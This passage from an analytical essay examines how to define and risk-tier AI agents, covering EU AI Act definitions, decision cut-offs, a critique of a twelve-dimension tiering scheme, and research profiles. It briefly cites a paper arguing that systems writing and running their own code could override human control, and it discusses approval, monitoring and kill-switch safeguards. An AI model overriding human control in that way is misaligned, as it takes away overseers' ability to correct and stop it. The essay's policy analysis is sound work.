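At a probability of 0.3, for example, the expected loss is 0.7 for calling it an agent and 1.2 for calling it a non-agent. In general, if the loss is *F* for a false alarm and *M* for a miss, the cut-off is *F*/(*F* + *M*). It is 0.5 when the two mistakes are equally bad and 0.01 when a miss is 99 times as bad.

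A low cut-off produces many false alarms. Of the systems just above 0.2, about four in five will not be agents. The evaluator accepts this because each miss would be as bad as four false alarms.

The formula needs a probability, and a rubric score of 0.2 doesn't mean that a system has a 20% chance of being an agent. To convert scores into probabilities, evaluators would have to find out what share of the systems with a given score are agents, which requires a way to identify agents without the rubric. Under a statute, a court could decide which systems are agents. A safety team could avoid the problem by estimating the probability of something it can observe, such as a system causing damage through an action nobody approved.

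### Required and optional elements in EU law

Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The system must also infer from its input how to generate outputs, such as content or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain which elements a system needs. The European Commission approved a draft in February and adopted the guidelines in July. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

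Autonomy is a required element, but the Commission sets a low minimum. A system is autonomous enough if it can produce an output that no person controls by hand or specifies exactly. The chat model without tools meets this condition, even though it does nothing until a person prompts it. A developer could not escape the Act by requiring human approval for each step a coding agent takes, because the agent would still generate its own plans and code.

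Adaptiveness, which here means learning while in use, is optional. A spam filter that learned from labelled emails and then stopped learning can still be an AI system. If adaptiveness were required, a developer could avoid the Act by switching off learning before release.

Article 3(1) is a list of necessary conditions, even though "may" and "varying" make it look more flexible. Adaptiveness would count towards being an AI system in a cluster definition, but here the same systems would qualify if legislators deleted the clause that mentions it.

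Inference is the condition that excludes most ordinary software. The nightly script works more independently than the chat model, but it is not an AI system because people wrote all the rules it follows. The thermostat probably fails to qualify for the same reason.

It is harder to say where inference begins. The Commission lists search methods among the techniques that enable inference, but excludes a chess program that uses minimax, which searches through possible moves. The law firm Matheson complains in *EU Commission publishes Guidelines on definition of an "AI system"* that the guidelines do not give businesses the certainty they had hoped for. Another firm, CMS, points out in *"AI systems" within the meaning of the AI Act* that legal certainty conflicts with the flexibility to cover future technology.

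*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) calls the AI Act's lack of a definition of "agent" a deliberate choice, because the Act regulates AI systems whatever their architecture. In *How are AI agents addressed within AI Act*, the Commission considers the existing definitions sufficient to cover agents. However, Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned that the definition may not capture agents' autonomous actions.

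The coding agent falls under Article 3(1), so the Act can apply to it. But the article does not distinguish the agent from the chat model, since both exceed its low minimum for autonomy. A legislator who wanted to impose special duties on agents would need a further test.

The Act already uses further tests to decide which AI systems are subject to duties. The Commission says the vast majority are subject to none, because the duties mainly concern prohibited practices, high-risk systems and a few cases that require transparency. So including a harmless system in the basic definition creates little burden, but a system that the definition misses never reaches the later tests. By the cost formula, the basic definition should therefore be broad.

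### Designing around a definition

A developer who wants to avoid the AI Act would gain most by avoiding inference. Suppose a bank uses a model trained on past loans to decide who gets a loan. The bank could replace the model with a points table that its staff write, such as 10 points for a steady job and 5 for owning a home. The table would probably fall outside the Act's definition of an AI system.

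The bank might also try to copy its table from the learned model. This would probably not work, because the Commission considers how developers built a system as well as how it runs. Its exclusion for basic data processing covers only systems that involve no learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage. The outcome is less clear if the staff studied the model's decisions and then wrote their own rules.

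Changing a system to avoid a legal definition is not always harmful. Replacing a learned model with a points table might serve one of the law's aims, because a table is easier to inspect. But an unfair table can refuse the same applicants as an unfair model, and those applicants would lose the Act's protection.

The form of a definition affects how easily a developer can avoid it. If a system must have planning, independence and memory to count as an agent, the developer can avoid the definition by removing any one of them, and will remove whichever is easiest to do without. If any three of five properties are enough, the developer of a system with all five has to remove three. A counting rule is therefore harder to avoid for developers of highly agentic systems, though the developer of a system with exactly three properties still has to remove only one.

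Legislators can also write two alternative conditions, so that a developer has to avoid both. The first amendments to the AI Act, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), include an example in the revised definition of "safety component", which helps determine whether a system is high-risk. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They leave Article 3(1) unchanged and postpone the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

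A component now has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. The provider determines that purpose, so a manufacturer could try to avoid the rule by describing its software as a convenience. But the new rules also cover any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety. Software that shortens lift waiting times would still be covered if a fault could open the doors between floors.

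### When should one dangerous property be enough?

In safety decisions, a threshold triggers safeguards such as closer monitoring. A high score on one dangerous property can be enough to trigger them, even if the system scores low on other properties.

One property should be enough to act as the trigger if a high score on it makes the risk unacceptable even when every other property is at its safest. Otherwise the trigger should be a combination of properties. Suppose an agent makes one serious mistake a month, and a person who approves its actions catches nine mistakes in ten. The table gives the expected monthly loss for three sets of permissions.

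| Permissions | Loss from an uncaught mistake | Expected loss with approval | Expected loss without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small refunds | $100 | $10 | $100 |
| Supplier payments | $10,000 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Control of a power station | $10 million | $1 million | $10 million |

If the company tolerates an expected loss of $5,000 a month, an agent that pays suppliers needs extra safeguards only when nobody approves its payments. An agent that controls the power station needs them even when someone approves its actions. Working without approval is not enough to require extra safeguards, because an unsupervised agent that can only make small refunds has an expected loss of $100 a month.

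In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) use a single property to decide which systems nobody should develop. They argue against systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints, because such systems could override human control. They base this on a review of research, products and other published descriptions of agents, not on a comparison of how often different agents cause harm.

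Whether the coding agent reaches the top level depends on which wording of their condition a company uses. In their table of levels, a system reaches the top if it creates and runs new code, which the coding agent does whenever it tests a repair. But the coding agent does not meet the stricter description in their text, because it works within constraints, such as having to ask before it installs software or publishes changes.

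### A risk-tiering scheme for agents

In the risk framework that Liu and colleagues published in July 2026, a single property can also determine an agent's risk tier. An assessor scores the agent from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, authority to act, memory, reversibility, data sensitivity and "blast radius" (how widely a failure could cause harm). The assessor also chooses one of Feng and colleagues' five levels of autonomy. The scores and the level determine the tier.

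| Tier | Rule | Examples of safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Every score is 1 and the average is below 1.5 | Documentation, audit logs |
| Medium | The highest score is 2, or the average is at least 1.5 | Enhanced monitoring, a kill switch |
| High | Any score is 3, or the autonomy level is 5 | Outside validation, continuous monitoring |

Autonomy levels 3 and 4 can also move a borderline system from low to medium.

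The average never changes the result. If every score is 1, the average is 1, and if the average is at least 1.5, some score must be 2 or 3. The highest score already separates the low tier from the medium tier, which Liu and colleagues say averaging does.

As a result, the rule does not account for risks that build up from several moderate scores. An agent that scores 2 on all twelve dimensions averages 2 and is in the medium tier. In Liu and colleagues' example, a system that only advises people averages 1.42 but is in the high tier, because it handles regulated data and so scores 3 for data sensitivity. That may be the right tier for the advisory system, but the first agent could be more dangerous.

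The rule can also be too strict. An assistant with long-term memory gets a 3 for memory, so it would be in the same tier as a surgical robot even if it remembered only its user's favourite font. Memory is mainly a risk when an agent also handles sensitive data, so the two together would be a better trigger.

Liu and colleagues consider the objection that their rule is too restrictive and may discourage useful products. They reply that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one. This is a good reason to let irreversible harm determine the tier, but a much weaker reason to let a property do so when it is dangerous only in combination with others.

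Rating errors also matter more when a single 3 on any of twelve dimensions puts an agent in the high tier. Suppose an agent deserves no 3s, but an assessor wrongly gives one on each dimension 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%, so almost half of such agents would be placed in the high tier by mistake.

A score that is too low can put a system in too low a tier. Liu and colleagues describe transaction agents as able to make purchases and payments, but give them a 1 for authority to act, the score for read-only or advisory systems. A 3, their rubric's score for full authority over transactions, would move these agents from the medium tier to the high tier.

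To illustrate their scheme, Liu and colleagues scored seven typical kinds of agent, placing four in the high tier, three in the medium tier and none in the low tier. One of the medium-tier agents was a tool that only suggests code, although they indicate in another table that such tools should be in the low tier. They acknowledge that different users may give different scores. They do not report how far independent assessors agree or whether high-tier agents cause more harm, so their scheme is still an untested proposal.

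### Profiles for research

Researchers who follow AI systems over time rarely have to decide whether each one is an agent. For them, a profile of separate scores is usually better than a single combined score. Suppose a product scores 0.8 for planning and 0.4 for independence, and two years later it scores 0.4 and 0.8. Its mean is 0.6 both times, although the product has changed greatly.

Researchers can also calculate new totals from old profiles when someone proposes a better combination rule, but they cannot recover a profile from a total. Yes-or-no verdicts preserve even less information. The second AI Agent Index listed fewer than half as many systems as the first only because its inclusion rules had changed, so the drop does not show that agents became rarer.

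Profiles are comparable over time only if the levels keep the same meaning. Raters may become stricter as systems improve, so behaviour that once earned a 3 for planning may later earn a 2. To check for this, researchers could mix some old cases with the new ones each year and ask raters to score them all without seeing the original scores.

The disadvantage of profiles is that they often do not give a single answer. If scores on five properties were unrelated, one system would outscore the other on all five in only one in 16 randomly chosen pairs. Researchers would have to choose weights to rank the systems in the other pairs, and a cut-off to count the agents in use. If they don't, readers may make their own choices, perhaps by looking only at the most alarming score. Researchers can reduce this problem by publishing the profile with a few totals whose formulas they fixed in advance.

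### One definition or several?

A shared definition would make figures from different sources comparable. Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, cite a KPMG report that the share of organisations deploying AI agents rose from about 11% in the first quarter of 2025 to 42% in the third. If the organisations decided for themselves what counted as an agent, some of the increase may reflect wider use of the word.

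A single definition would also prevent companies from choosing whichever definition suits them. A company could otherwise tell investors that its product is an autonomous agent and tell a regulator that the same product is an ordinary assistant. Under a shared definition, at least one of these statements would be false.

Different purposes need different definitions. A single cut-off might lead safety teams to miss dangerous systems or legislators to impose costly duties on harmless ones. EU law already allows the same term to have different meanings in different laws. In *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems*, the law firm Arthur Cox explains that the Commission treats "safety component" in the AI Act as independent of the term's definitions in other product laws.

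Raji and Bashir quote Singapore's 2026 framework for agentic AI, which lists features that agents "usually possess", including some independent planning and action over several steps. This wording works well in guidance because it helps readers recognise typical agents. But in a statute, "usually" would let a company argue that its product is an exception.

It is probably better to share the measurements and let each user set the rule. Evaluators would agree on one rubric, and a legislator, a safety team and a researcher could then combine the same scores in different ways and set different cut-offs. Each would publish their rule before seeing the scores, so nobody could choose one to get a convenient result. A company that called its product an agent in one setting but not in another would have to cite the rules that justified the difference.

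Companies could still manipulate their scores under this arrangement, because they supply much of the evidence and could leave out settings or logs that would raise a score. A regulator could treat missing evidence as grounds for an inspection, while a researcher would record the score as unknown.
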